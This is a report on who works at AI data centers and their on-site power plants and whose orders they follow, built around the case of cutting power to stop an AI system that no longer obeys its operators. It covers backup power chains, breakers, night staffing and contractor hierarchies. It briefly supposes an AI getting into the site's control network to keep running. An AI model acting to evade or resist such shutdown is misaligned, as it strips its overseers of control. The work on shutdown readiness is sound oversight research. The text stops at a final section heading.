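# Who works at AI data centers and their power plants, and whose orders they would follow

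## The site, its power supply and the five conditions for switching it off

An AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of several buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. It has a fairly small staff of guards and technicians, who maintain the computers, power and cooling. If the owner has built a gas-fired power plant next to the data center, the staff also includes the people who run its turbines. These workers are usually employed by several companies, and control software does part of the work.

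People often name cutting the power as the last resort for stopping an AI system that no longer obeys its operators. The person who cuts it has an employer, safety rules to follow and their own judgment. If the AI company, the building's owner and a public official gave that person different instructions, it isn't obvious whose would count. Federal security guidance for AI data centers is still being written. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, the systems that manage power and cooling, and the staff to a separate effort.

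### What stands on a campus

A data center looks much like a warehouse from the road. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, describes buildings ranging from a few thousand square feet to more than a million. The industry mostly measures size by power, though. JLARC's staff put a small data center at 5 to 20 megawatts (MW) and a larger one at 100 MW or more, and some campuses now exceed 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW.

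Before AI, an operator might have put up one building of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet in a city. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) describes the new sites as millions of square feet spread over hundreds or even thousands of acres, in places such as the Texas Hill Country or the Arizona desert. The computers stand in rows of cabinets, called racks, in large rooms called data halls. An AI rack holds far more computing equipment than an ordinary one. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, gives the example of an Nvidia rack a little over two meters tall. It holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack elsewhere commonly uses.

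All of that power turns into heat, and fans can't remove it fast enough. Liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes their heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the hall to chillers. Some chillers send the heat to towers where water evaporates, and others blow outside air over coils. With either type, much of the cooling plant has to stand outdoors, so anyone with satellite images can use it to recognize a data center, as Epoch AI points out.

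The high-voltage line usually comes in at a substation near the halls. There are always backup generators nearby, nearly all of them diesel. Many sites also have fencing, floodlights and access controls.

A growing number of campuses are adding their own power plants, mostly to avoid waiting for the grid. Engineers call this on-site generation, or behind-the-meter power, because the electricity reaches the halls without passing through the utility's meter. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work needed to supply it takes 5 to 10 years. Since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required data centers of 10 MVA or more (roughly 10 MW) to have generation on or near the site.

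How common this becomes will depend on which developers carry out their plans. *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* (Marshall, 2026) reports an analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers, which found that developers intend to build their own power supply for 30 percent of planned capacity, most of them with gas. Far fewer intend to run mainly on their own plant. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 such projects, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity in total, and reports that New Mexico's top land official had just rejected the gas pipeline for one 2.5 GW campus.

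Two kinds of company run most of these data centers. Hyperscale operators such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft run very large data centers for their own services, sometimes in leased buildings. A colocation operator rents space to tenants, often 20 or more, and supplies the power, cooling and guards, while each tenant looks after its own computers. An AI campus can mix these arrangements. For the campus at Abilene, Texas, Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists Crusoe as developer and operator, Oracle as the leaseholder that runs the cloud computing, and OpenAI as the end customer.

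Abilene has both a grid connection and gas turbines, and accounts differ on which is the main supply. Epoch AI described the site as starting on its own gas power and adding the grid later. Crusoe says the site draws primarily from the grid. Cleanview, working from permits and satellite images, guesses that the turbines serve first as the main supply and later as backup. This matters to anyone who wants to switch the campus off, because it determines how much of the power comes from the grid and how much from whoever runs the turbines.

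### From the power line to the chip

Electricity reaches a campus at high voltage, which is lowered in several steps on the way to the computers. Because power is voltage times current, delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, which wastes more energy as heat in the wires. Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* that a one-megawatt rack on the usual 48-volt supply would need about 20,000 amperes. At 800 volts, which several large operators are moving to, the same rack would need 1,250. Designers therefore try to keep the voltage high until the electricity is close to the chip.

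*Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes the usual chain of equipment. At the substation, large transformers lower the supply to a medium voltage, commonly between 12,000 and 35,000 volts. On-site turbines usually connect at about this voltage, so the rest of the path is the same whichever source is running. Switchgear, which consists of metal cabinets of breakers, switches and protective devices, then divides the supply among separate feeders, one for each block of the campus. At each block, a smaller transformer lowers the voltage again, to 480 volts in a typical American building, and a switchboard passes the power to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS).

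The UPS is a set of batteries and electronics that normally smooths the supply and powers the computers by itself when the supply dips or fails. If the failure lasts, the block's standby generator starts and an automatic transfer switch moves the load to it. After the UPS, distribution units divide the power among the racks. Inside each rack, the power passes through more fuses and breakers to power supplies that convert it to 48 volts DC. Small converters beside the chips then lower the voltage to less than one volt for the chips.

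For a site with 100 MW of computers, Challa and colleagues count 40 blocks in 7 data halls, each block with its own transformer, standby generator, transfer switch and switchboard. The site has 160 UPS modules and 480 distribution units in total. At 500 MW, the count is 200 blocks in 34 halls, with 2,400 distribution units. These are planning figures for a reference design, and real sites will differ. A full hall in that design powers 15 MW of computers, 1.5 times as much as the town of 10,000 people uses. The equipment list includes no master switch for the campus, but each block has its own feeder, so staff can isolate one block and leave its neighbors running.

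Nearly everything in the power chain is there to keep the computers running when a supply fails, which makes them harder to shut down deliberately. If only the grid connection is cut, the batteries take over and the generators start. In July 2026 the gas turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours, and the site ran on its diesel generators, Axios reports. That outage was accidental and the site was far smaller than the big AI campuses, but the backup is meant to work the same way after a deliberate cut. Lee and colleagues also describe racks with their own batteries, which can replace the central UPS altogether. Cutting the power to a hall therefore means dealing with every source that feeds it and with the equipment that would bring in another.

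### What a breaker does

A breaker is a switch that can interrupt a circuit while current is flowing through it. Most people have a panel of small ones at home. *Protection and Switching*, a page for the public from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, compares these to the much larger breakers in a substation, which workers open for maintenance and which trip on a short circuit. For equipment of up to 600 volts, the definition used by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires a breaker to open and close "by nonautomatic means" and also to open automatically when the current passes a preset level.

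A breaker can open in three ways. Someone can work it by hand at the cabinet. Someone in a control room, on the site or far from it, can send a signal that energizes a coil in the breaker and releases its mechanism. Or a protective relay, a device that measures current and voltage, can detect a fault and send the trip signal automatically. *Circuit breakers*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, gives two to five cycles of the power frequency as the typical time to clear a fault. On the American grid, which runs at 60 cycles a second, that is less than a tenth of a second, too fast for a person to do the relay's job.

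Opening a breaker remotely or automatically requires a working control circuit, but opening it by hand may not. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *High-Voltage Electrical Safety Orders* require high-voltage breakers to have "an accessible mechanical or other approved means for manual tripping, independent of control power". A trained worker at such a breaker can therefore open it when a remote command might fail because the control system is dead or malfunctioning. This rule covers only one class of equipment in one state.

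Opening a breaker does not by itself make equipment safe to touch. OSHA considers a part de-energized only when it has no electrical connection to any source and holds no charge, and a data hall with batteries and generators has several sources. Utilities therefore also install disconnect switches, which workers open after the breaker has stopped the current. An open switch leaves a visible gap that shows the circuit is disconnected.

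### Who is on the site

Six kinds of people turn up on a large campus, though a given site may lack some of them at a given hour.

- Server technicians install, repair and replace the computers and their cabling; in a colocation building they often work for the tenant.
- Critical facilities technicians run and repair the power and cooling equipment, from the switchgear to the chillers.
- Power plant operators run the turbines, where the campus has on-site generation.
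- Guards watch the gate and the buildings and decide who comes in.
- Construction crews build the next phase, sometimes for years, while finished halls are already running.
- Visiting vendors come from the makers of turbines, chillers, UPS units and other machines to service them, and then leave.

Most of the people on this list could not turn the site off, and the reasons vary.

### Five conditions

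To cut the power on someone's order, a person must meet five conditions at the same time. They must be *present*, meaning physically at the equipment. They must be *able*, meaning they know what feeds what and have the skill and means to open the right equipment without getting hurt. They must be *allowed* to operate that equipment by their employer, the site's rules and the law. They must be *instructed* to cut the power by someone whose orders they take. And they must be *willing*, meaning they understand the order and carry it out.

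American safety law already separates some of these conditions. *Subpart S*, the North Carolina Department of Labor's guide to the federal electrical rules, defines a qualified person as someone with training and "demonstrated skills and knowledge" in the equipment and its hazards, which is close to *able*. OSHA's designated employee is someone who knows enough to perform specific duties and has been assigned to them by the employer, which adds *allowed*. Neither term covers who may give the order or whether the worker will follow it.

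Permission can also involve people outside the site. A very large load that drops off suddenly can disturb the grid's frequency and voltage, and some grid operators limit how fast a big customer may change its power draw. Alberta's limit is 10 MW a minute, according to Song and colleagues. At that rate, a 500 MW campus would take 50 minutes to stop drawing power.

Suppose an AI company rents a hall from a colocation operator and wants its power shut off at three in the morning. The network link to the building's controls is down, so somebody has to open the breakers by hand. The guard at the gate is present but has never opened a breaker. The engineer who knows the hall best is able and allowed to do it, and has been told to, but she is at home ninety minutes away. If the link were up, she might open the breakers from home without needing to be present, as long as the network and the control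 software carried out her commands. But if the fear is that an AI system has got into that same network, remote control is the least trustworthy way to shut off the power.

A vendor's electrician servicing a UPS down the corridor is present and able, but his contract lets him work only on that machine. The critical facilities technician on shift is present, able and allowed, but she works for the colocation operator and the call she gets is from the tenant. The tenant can only make a request, and an instruction has to come from her own supervisor. When her supervisor calls, she still has to decide whether to comply. She may think the voice on the phone is fake, know that a colleague has his hands in the equipment, or believe that the order is wrong.

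## How many people are there

Only someone on the site can cut the power by hand, so it matters how many people are there at three in the morning. Published figures rarely show this because they mix up four different numbers. *Promised jobs* are the ones a company announces before a site opens, sometimes as a binding minimum but more often as a hope. *Jobs on a payroll* are the ones people hold there, and their total is the headcount. *People on shift* are the part of the headcount present at a given hour. *Construction workers* build the next hall and then mostly leave, but for a few years they can outnumber everyone else many times over.

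### Promised jobs

There are at least four different figures for jobs at the Abilene campus. Bloomberg News (2025), working from city documents, reported that the project must create at least 57 full-time jobs, at an average wage of $57,600. The city's development corporation expected 100 jobs from the first phase alone. In September 2025, Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700 jobs on site, counting an expansion nearby. By August 2026, Oracle's representatives were saying the completed campus would have 1,000 long-term jobs, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026).

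Part of the fall from 1,700 to 1,000 may come from the expansion, which OpenAI decided against in March 2026 and Microsoft took over, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). The gap between 57 and 1,000 probably has more to do with 57 being a guarantee and 1,000 a forecast. A developer that creates fewer jobs than it guaranteed risks a dispute over its tax break, so it has reason to guarantee very few. A large forecast carries no such risk, and it pleases the city.

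Other Texas agreements are similar. The Texas Tribune's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in local taxes* (2026) covers 53 local tax agreements at 34 data centers. The agreements guarantee a total of 465 jobs, or about 14 per data center, and roughly half guarantee none. In El Paso, Meta has to create and maintain only 50 jobs, though its project has grown from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion since the company signed its agreement. These figures are minimums, and the companies say they expect to create many hundreds more jobs.

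Oracle makes the boldest claim about permanent staff. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Josh Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president there, wrote that AI data centers employ "typically more than a thousand per site" as operations begin and grow. He expected Oracle to hire nearly 8,000 people across the five campuses he named in Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin, an average of about 1,600 each. That fits Oracle's earlier promises of more than 1,600 jobs at its second Texas campus and more than 1,500 in New Mexico. But Abilene was the only campus he described as already operating, so "typically" can't be based on much experience.

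Meta expects far fewer workers per gigawatt. Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Lands $81.6B in Data Centers but Tax Break Total Unknown* reports that the company expects 1,000 operational jobs at Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) gives Hyperion's planned capacity as 5 GW, about four times that of Abilene. Either one of the two companies has made a bad estimate or they are counting different people, and there is no way to tell which until the sites are finished.

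### Jobs on a payroll

Several data center representatives told staff of Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. That is one worker for every 5,000 square feet, compared with one for every 650 in some distribution warehouses. JLARC did not present the 50-worker figure as a count.

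JLARC's staff also made their own statewide estimate of over 8,000 full-time jobs in fiscal year 2023, including contract workers. Virginia has more than 63 million square feet of data centers, so one worker per 5,000 square feet would give a higher figure, about 12,600 people. Timing may explain some of the difference, since operators built over a quarter of that space in 2022 and 2023 and new halls take time to fill. Still, 50 workers per building may be a bit high.

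The lowest estimates come from Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that wants a national moratorium on new data centers and so has reason to prefer a small number. The group's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) uses figures from Virginia, where the main electric utility, Dominion Energy, connected 1,910 MW of data centers in 2023 and 2024. The state added 2,148 jobs in the federal category for data processing and web hosting, which includes data centers. Dividing the jobs by the megawatts gives 1.12 jobs for each megawatt added.

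The group calculated its national figure of "as few as 23,000" separately. It estimated that 7,600 people worked in Virginia's data centers in 2024. Virginia has about a third of US capacity, so the national total is about 23,000 if the rest of the country employs people at the same rate. That is 1.5 workers per megawatt, compared with 1.6 in JLARC's estimate.

A campaign group and JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditors, reached similar figures for the state, which is reassuring, though the match may be partly luck. Federal statistics sort workers by their employer's industry, so a guard who works for a security company would not appear under data processing, while JLARC counted contractors. The federal category also includes people who never go near a data center, which raises its count.

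PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, put direct employment at 603,000 in 2023, about 26 times as high. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, commissioned that study. Food & Water Watch, a critic of the study, says PwC counted everyone in the federal category, which also covers support for web hosting and optical scanning, and counted each part-time job as a whole job. State figures support this criticism. Virginia has about 33 percent of the country's data center capacity but only 4 percent of the jobs in that category, and PwC ranked it ninth for data center employment, behind California, Texas and Florida.

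If Virginia's 5,050 MW is a third of US data center capacity, PwC's total of 603,000 jobs would mean about 39 people per megawatt. A 100 MW site would then employ 3,900 people, nearly four times as many as Oracle expects at the finished Abilene site, which would have twelve times the capacity. PwC's total may be reasonable for the wider industry, but it isn't a useful estimate of how many people work on site.

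*Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports that colocation operators employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscale operators. This is partly because colocation operators serve tenants, and 11 percent of their staff work in on-premises sales and customer support, compared with 0.8 percent at hyperscale companies. Hyperscale companies employ many engineers, who can work from a distant headquarters.

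A hyperscale campus can have more people than a colocation campus even with fewer people per square foot, because it can be much larger. Revelio Labs puts a colocation campus at about 100,000 square feet, while a hyperscale campus can exceed 2.5 million. With 25 times the area and a tenth of the staff per square foot, the hyperscale campus would have two and a half times as many people.

I would not use Revelio's total, however.

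Extrapolating from its rates, the firm estimates that the 700 or so US data centers now under construction will create 700,000 to 2.5 million on-site jobs, or at least 1,000 each. Even if all 700 were campuses of 2.5 million square feet, staffed as the industry described to JLARC, the total would be 350,000 jobs.

Economists have approached the question by looking at local employment. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places where companies built data centers with places where they announced one and then canceled it. Because data centers tend to go to counties that were already growing fast, this comparison keeps the earlier growth from inflating the result. A typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs after its first large data center. Biz New Orleans' *2026 Study Questions Data Centers Job Impact* describes a study of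 254 Texas counties in which Michael Hicks and colleagues found little reliable evidence of lasting growth. Both results are possible for sites that employ a hundred people, because a technician hired from another local employer adds nothing to the county's total. Both studies use data only through 2024, before Abilene opened.

The AI campus in Abilene has been running since September 2025, but the figures Oracle and Crusoe have given for it are forecasts or numbers of construction workers, not payroll counts. Senate investigators asked seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about data center jobs. Many allegedly refused to give numbers of permanent jobs, and the few that answered pointed to about one job per megawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*. The closest figure to a payroll count is for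 Microsoft, which had 325 employees across all its Texas data centers according to an April 2024 report cited by Bloomberg News. The company expected 791 by the end of 2026, but that number includes contractors.

### How many are there at night

In a building with 50 workers, most are off duty at any given hour. A post that someone must fill at all times, such as watching the power and cooling alarms, takes 4.2 full-time workers, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40. Vacations, illness and training raise that to about 5.

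If 15 of the 50 full-time workers in the typical building work only weekday daytime hours, as managers, planners or storekeepers might, the other 35 can fill seven posts around the clock. The building would then have 22 people in it on a weekday afternoon and seven at night. The day staff would cover only 40 of the week's 168 hours, so those seven would be the whole crew for more than three-quarters of the week.

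The estimate of seven people at night assumes that 15 work only days. If 25 worked only days, five people would be there at night, and if 5 did, there would be nine. Some of the night crew are guards and some look after servers. If those two groups make up four of the seven, that leaves three critical facilities technicians who might know the switchgear.

### Scaling up to a gigawatt

The largest AI campuses are far bigger than that building, and the jobs-per-megawatt rates above give very different job estimates for a 1 GW campus.

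| Rate | Workers per MW | Workers at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| JLARC's estimate of Virginia jobs, divided by the power those sites use | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| Jobs added per megawatt connected in Virginia, from Food & Water Watch | 1.12 | 1,120 |
| Company answers to the Senate, from Tom's Hardware | about 1 | about 1,000 |
| Oracle's promise for Abilene, from Texas Public Radio | 0.8 | 830 |
| One worker per 5,000 square feet, applied to Abilene's 4 million square feet | 0.7 | 670 |
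| Meta's promise for Hyperion, from Biz New Orleans | 0.2 | 200 |

If the same share of staff worked nights as in the small building, between 28 and about 220 people would be on the campus at 3 a.m. That range is too wide to be much use. The higher figures may be too high because they come from Virginia, where data centers use about 80 watts per square foot on average. Abilene is designed for about 300, so each megawatt takes up roughly a quarter of the floor space it does in Virginia, with fewer racks and doors to check.

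Small sites also raise the average number of workers per megawatt. Virginia's 5,050 MW is spread over about 150 sites, an average of 34 MW each. Each site needs someone to watch the alarms at night, whether it draws 5 MW or 50 MW, while a big campus can share that person among several halls.

Other factors increase the number of workers needed. Liquid cooling adds pipes, pumps and possible leaks, and on-site generation adds a turbine crew. Uptime Institute, a firm that certifies and studies data centers, says large AI facilities need more staff for major new projects and different skills to handle the heat. Hardly anyone has run a gigawatt campus long enough to know whether these factors outweigh the ones that reduce staffing.

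A finished 1 GW campus probably has a few hundred to about a thousand permanent workers. If Abilene had 1,000, about 140 would be on site at night, or about 17 per building if they were spread evenly across its eight buildings.

### Construction workers on a running campus

All of these estimates leave out construction workers. Data center representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 workers are on site at the height of construction of a single building, thirty times the permanent staff of a typical one. Biz New Orleans reports that Georgia's state evaluators attributed 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operational jobs to the state's data center tax exemption. Announcements often combine construction and operational jobs into one total. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, warns that a project with thousands of construction jobs may end up employing fewer than a tenth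 as many people.

An AI campus opens in stages, because its owners want each hall to earn money as soon as it works. A single building takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to JLARC, and a whole campus can take five years or more. During that time the campus has two workforces, one running the finished halls and a much larger one building the rest.

Abilene has been partly running and partly under construction since its first building opened. In September 2025, with one building running, Oracle reported more than 6,400 construction workers on site every day. By March 2026 Crusoe had finished two buildings and was still working on six. That spring Cleanview described 5,000 workers "working through the night" to finish the campus. If a quarter of Oracle's promised 1,000 staff were in place by then, about 35 of them would have been on a night shift.

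Construction will continue after those buildings are done. Crusoe (2026) expected to complete the eighth by the end of the year, and it had already begun clearing land for the Microsoft campus next door, where it plans to switch on the first building in mid-2027. For at least part of that time, thousands of builders will be working beside one of the largest AI data centers in the world.

Pitcock's figure of "more than 8,000" construction workers at Abilene includes everyone who had worked on the project up to March 2026, while Oracle's 6,400 was a daily figure. On a large project, a running total can be much larger than the number of workers there on any one day, because the people who pour concrete leave long before the electricians finish.

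Several times more people have some kind of access to a data center campus during construction than ever will afterward, though a construction worker who can get through the gate can't necessarily get into a live hall. Many of the construction workers are electricians, who may understand the equipment they have just installed better than the permanent staff do. They can operate a breaker but mostly aren't allowed to. They take their knowledge with them when the job ends, but some come back, because a data center has hundreds of electrical and mechanical parts that wear out, and operators often change the power and cooling when they replace the computers.

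### Too few qualified people

Operators are also struggling to fill the permanent jobs. Uptime Institute surveyed more than 800 data center owners and operators around the world in April and May 2026. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53 percent of those who answered the question had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. Competitors had hired staff away from 28 percent of them, and 10 percent had lost people to other industries.

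The shortage of electrical skills has grown fastest. In 2026, 38 percent of operators reported this shortage, up 13 percentage points from 2023. The same share reported a shortage of junior and mid-level operations staff, while 35 percent reported one in operations management and 34 percent in mechanical work. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the hiring difficulties to rising demand, the retirement of experienced staff and too few newcomers. New campuses need electricians to install the gigawatts of electrical equipment now going into them, and more electricians to run it.

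The survey counts managers who report a problem, not empty posts, and most respondents run conventional data centers, since those built for AI are still few. Job advertisements are consistent with its findings, however. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US postings mentioning data centers more than doubled in two years while postings overall fell by about 12 percent. About a quarter were for installation and maintenance workers, and the hourly ones offered around $10 an hour more than similar jobs elsewhere. The postings include some jobs that have little to do with data centers, and their number doesn't show how many people work there.

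Companies are responding partly by training people from scratch. Pitcock describes an Oracle trainee program whose first group was in Abilene, and says the company's data center jobs are open to people of any experience or education. In Northern Virginia, an electrical workers' union told JLARC that its apprenticeship classes had grown from 300 to 500 in several years. Those apprentices will eventually ease the shortage, but until then a new campus is likely to have many people still learning its equipment.

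Even a few vacancies quickly affect a night shift. In the building with 50 workers, 35 rotate to keep seven posts filled, so each post takes five people. If five of the 35 leave, the operator can drop one post, ask the remaining 30 to work about 17 percent more hours, or bring in contract workers, who may know the building less well.

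## Which companies employ them

A contract worker filling in on the night shift may do the same job as the technician beside him but report to a different company. The company whose AI models run in the building may have nobody on site.

Nearly everyone on a campus is somebody's *employee*, meaning that a company hires, pays and directs them and can dismiss them. A *contract worker* is also an employee, but of a firm that the site's operator hires to provide a service. An electrician on a maintenance company's payroll is that company's employee and the operator's contract worker. She is not an independent contractor, which means someone in business for themselves. On November 19, 2026, the US Department of Labor announced a new test for distinguishing employees from independent contractors. The test gives most weight to who controls the work and whether the worker can make a profit or a loss,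 according to the National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026). An electrician who works fixed shifts at one site for an hourly wage is almost certainly an employee.

A *landlord* owns the land or the building, and a *tenant* rents it. A *cloud customer* buys computing time on someone else's machines and doesn't have to rent space. A *facility manager* is a person or firm that the landlord or tenant hires to look after the building, its power and its cooling. When Google runs its own models in a data center it owns, it is the landlord, operator and user, but at Abilene different companies hold those roles.

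### The companies at Abilene

Lancium, which develops sites for data centers, owns the land, according to notes by Lockwood, who follows large AI computers. Robb (2025) writes in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* that Lancium's role is limited to finding the land and providing the power infrastructure.

A joint venture holds 900 acres of the site on a ground lease, which lets it put up buildings on land it doesn't own. According to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*, the partners are Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl Capital, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which contributed comparatively little money but brought the others together. Crusoe, the builder, started in 2018 as a cryptocurrency miner running on waste natural gas, and its leaders said in May 2025 that they had never built anything close to this size.

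Oracle rents the buildings. Siegler, a technology commentator, quotes a press report that the lease runs for 15 years and that Oracle would buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips for the site and lease the computing power to OpenAI. OpenAI is therefore the cloud customer, and the *OpenAI* entry in Baxtel, a data center directory, notes that it owns none of the real estate. According to the same press report, Stargate, the OpenAI-led venture that gave the campus its name, had not invested in the site either.

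Three contracts therefore separate OpenAI from the land: its own with Oracle, Oracle's lease from the joint venture, and the joint venture's lease from Lancium. A contract normally gives a company rights only against the others who signed it. So OpenAI can make demands of Oracle, but it ordinarily can't give orders to Crusoe's staff unless the companies have agreed to an exception.

Microsoft's campus next door will give Crusoe a second large customer. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, WTOP News reports, though the two companies increasingly develop AI separately. If Crusoe staffs the power plants at both campuses, its employees will supply electricity to two rivals.

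### Whose badge they wear

The server technicians at Abilene work for Oracle. An April job advertisement, *Data Center Technician 2* (2026), lists duties that include powering up the racks and handing the machines to other Oracle teams. Crusoe has hired its own full-time technicians for what its *Operations & Maintenance Technician I* calls "our power facility". Crusoe offered them $33 to $38 an hour plus equity, so even hourly workers can own a small part of a company that earns its money by keeping the campus running.

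It is harder to tell who employs the critical facilities technicians. Cleanview lists Crusoe as the site's operator, while Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) describes Oracle as operating the facilities as part of its cloud. Both could be right if Crusoe runs the buildings and Oracle runs the computers. But some landlords have the tenant run the whole building, including power and cooling, and either company could have hired a facility management firm. Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center* (2026) presents the campus simply as an Oracle data center, which doesn't settle who employs the technicians.

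| Workers at Abilene | Likely employer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Server technicians | Oracle | Oracle's job advertisements |
| Power plant technicians | Crusoe | Crusoe's job advertisement |
| Critical facilities technicians in the halls | Crusoe, Oracle or a contractor | Cleanview and Tom's Hardware name different operators |
| Guards | Probably a security contractor | The usual arrangement in Virginia, according to JLARC |
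| Construction crews | Mostly building contractors and their subcontractors | Common practice on large projects |

The people whose employer is least certain are the ones most likely to know the breakers.

### How much of the work goes to other firms

Industry representatives told JLARC that about half the staff of a typical building are contract workers. They said the data center company usually employs the facility managers, engineers, data technicians and maintenance staff directly, though JLARC says the tenant employs them in a colocation building. The contract workers include electricians, pipefitters and guards who work full time at the building. Outside firms therefore employ many of the workers with electrical skills.

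Other figures in JLARC's study allow a rough check. In its economic model, running Virginia's data centers directly accounts for 4,400 jobs a year, excluding contractors. Its staff estimate over 8,000 jobs with contractors included, which implies that about 45 percent of the workforce is on contract. The real share was probably a little lower in the year of the staff estimate, because 4,400 is an average over three years and 8,000 is for the last of them, when the industry was larger.

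Hyperscale operators are the most likely to outsource the management of their buildings, and companies with small data centers on their own premises are the least likely, according to the investment firm William Blair. Sheehan and Opitz (2026), in *Tips For Counsel As PE Eyes Data Center Facility Services*, attribute this partly to new campuses being built in smaller markets with few specialists, where operators rely on national contractors to supply the staff. Even large operators increasingly see mechanical and electrical work, security, power management and monitoring as jobs outside firms could do. Sheehan and Opitz are lawyers writing for investors who might buy such contractors, and William Blair's analysts cover the same business, so neither has much reason to understate the trend.

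CBRE and JLL, two large real estate services companies, run data centers for the owners. In *Full Stack Operations*, CBRE offers to manage a building's daily operation and maintenance as well as its computer hardware and software, and promises savings of at least 10 to 20 percent. Its example is an unnamed hyperscale client with more than 450 MW and an operating team of more than 140 people.

That is about 0.3 people per megawatt, close to Meta's forecast for Hyperion and far below the rates from Virginia. Filling one post around the clock takes five people, so 140 people could cover at most 28 posts. CBRE's client has sites in several regions, and if it had ten sites, each would have fewer than three such posts on average. The count of 140 comes from a vendor's sales page, though, and may leave out guards and server technicians. CBRE doesn't make clear how many of the 140 it employs directly.

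Some of the companies building specifically for AI are hiring facilities staff themselves. *Controls Technician* (2026), from Fluidstack, which supplies computing power to AI laboratories, advertises a full-time critical facilities job at sites in New York and Texas, paying $100,000 to $150,000 a year plus equity. A jobs website that carried Crusoe's advertisement also listed openings at Elon Musk's AI company xAI for a senior facilities technician in Memphis and for operations and maintenance staff there and in Southaven, Mississippi. Advertisements like these show that a company employs some technicians directly, but not how many contract workers work alongside them.

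### Who directs a contract worker

A contract technician's instructions pass through more steps than an employee's. The operator and the contractor typically sign a master service agreement that covers all their business, plus a work order for each site. The contractor's supervisor uses the work order to assign shifts and tasks. Like everyone else on site, the technician must also follow the operator's rules, such as which areas she may enter and which jobs need a permit.

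If the operator's own manager wants her to do something new, he can ask her, but he is usually supposed to go to her supervisor and, if the job is big enough, change the work order, which may cost extra. Sheehan and Opitz advise investors to look for contractors whose agreements handle such changes cleanly.

These contracts also give contractors a financial reason to keep the power on. Data center customers increasingly insist on credits or damages when service fails, and on strict rules for responding to incidents. A contractor that may have to pay for an outage has good reason to train its technicians never to cause one. A technician may have heard that message every week for years before anyone asks her to shut down a hall deliberately.

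Some contracts give the operator step-in rights, which let it take over the contractor's work if the contractor fails. To do that work with its own staff, the operator would need people who know the equipment, and it may have hired the contractor because it lacked them.

### When two companies count as the employer

American law sometimes treats a contractor and the company whose site it works on as *joint employers*. This can happen when the two share control over matters such as a worker's pay, schedule and duties, according to *NLRB reinstates 2020 joint employer rule* (2026) from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions. The test differs from law to law.

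The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) sets the joint-employer test for unions and collective bargaining. A federal court struck down the board's broad 2023 version before it took effect, and in February 2026 the board formally restored the narrower 2020 version. Under that version, a company is a joint employer only if it both possesses and exercises "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential term of the job, according to HR Law Watch's *NLRB Formally Withdraws Biden-Era Joint Employer Standard* (2026). PRIA's *NLRB Rolls Back Joint Employer Rule to 2020 Version* (2026) lists those terms as wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision and direction.

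An operator would probably not meet this test just by setting safety rules and telling its contractor what results it wants, but it might if its manager assigns the contractor's technicians their work every night and decides which of them to discipline.

The rule may not last. Campbell (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Judges Shred NLRB's Joint Employer Formula* that at a November 2026 hearing, two judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heavily criticized the board for ignoring powers that a company claims but hasn't used. That could matter at a data center, where the operator may hold rights over a contractor's crew for years without using them.

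Wage and leave law has its own test for joint employers, which the Department of Labor proposed to rewrite in April 2026. The new test would depend mainly on whether the company hires or fires the worker, substantially controls the schedule or conditions of work, sets the pay, and keeps the employment records, according to Foley's *“Joint” at the Hip?*. A shared safety policy alone would not be enough, according to The Employer Handbook's *How Much Control Does It Take to Become a Joint Employer?* (2026). Power that a company holds but doesn't use could count under this test, though, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers. The final version was under White House review on November 20, according to Littler's *Policy Week In Review* (2026).

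These tests determine who has to bargain with a technician's union or owes her unpaid wages, not who may order her to open a breaker. But they give an operator that wants to avoid those duties a reason to talk to the contractor's supervisor instead of to her. Over time she gets used to taking orders from one person, a supervisor who works for neither the operator nor the AI company.

### Dismissal, training and contact with the AI company

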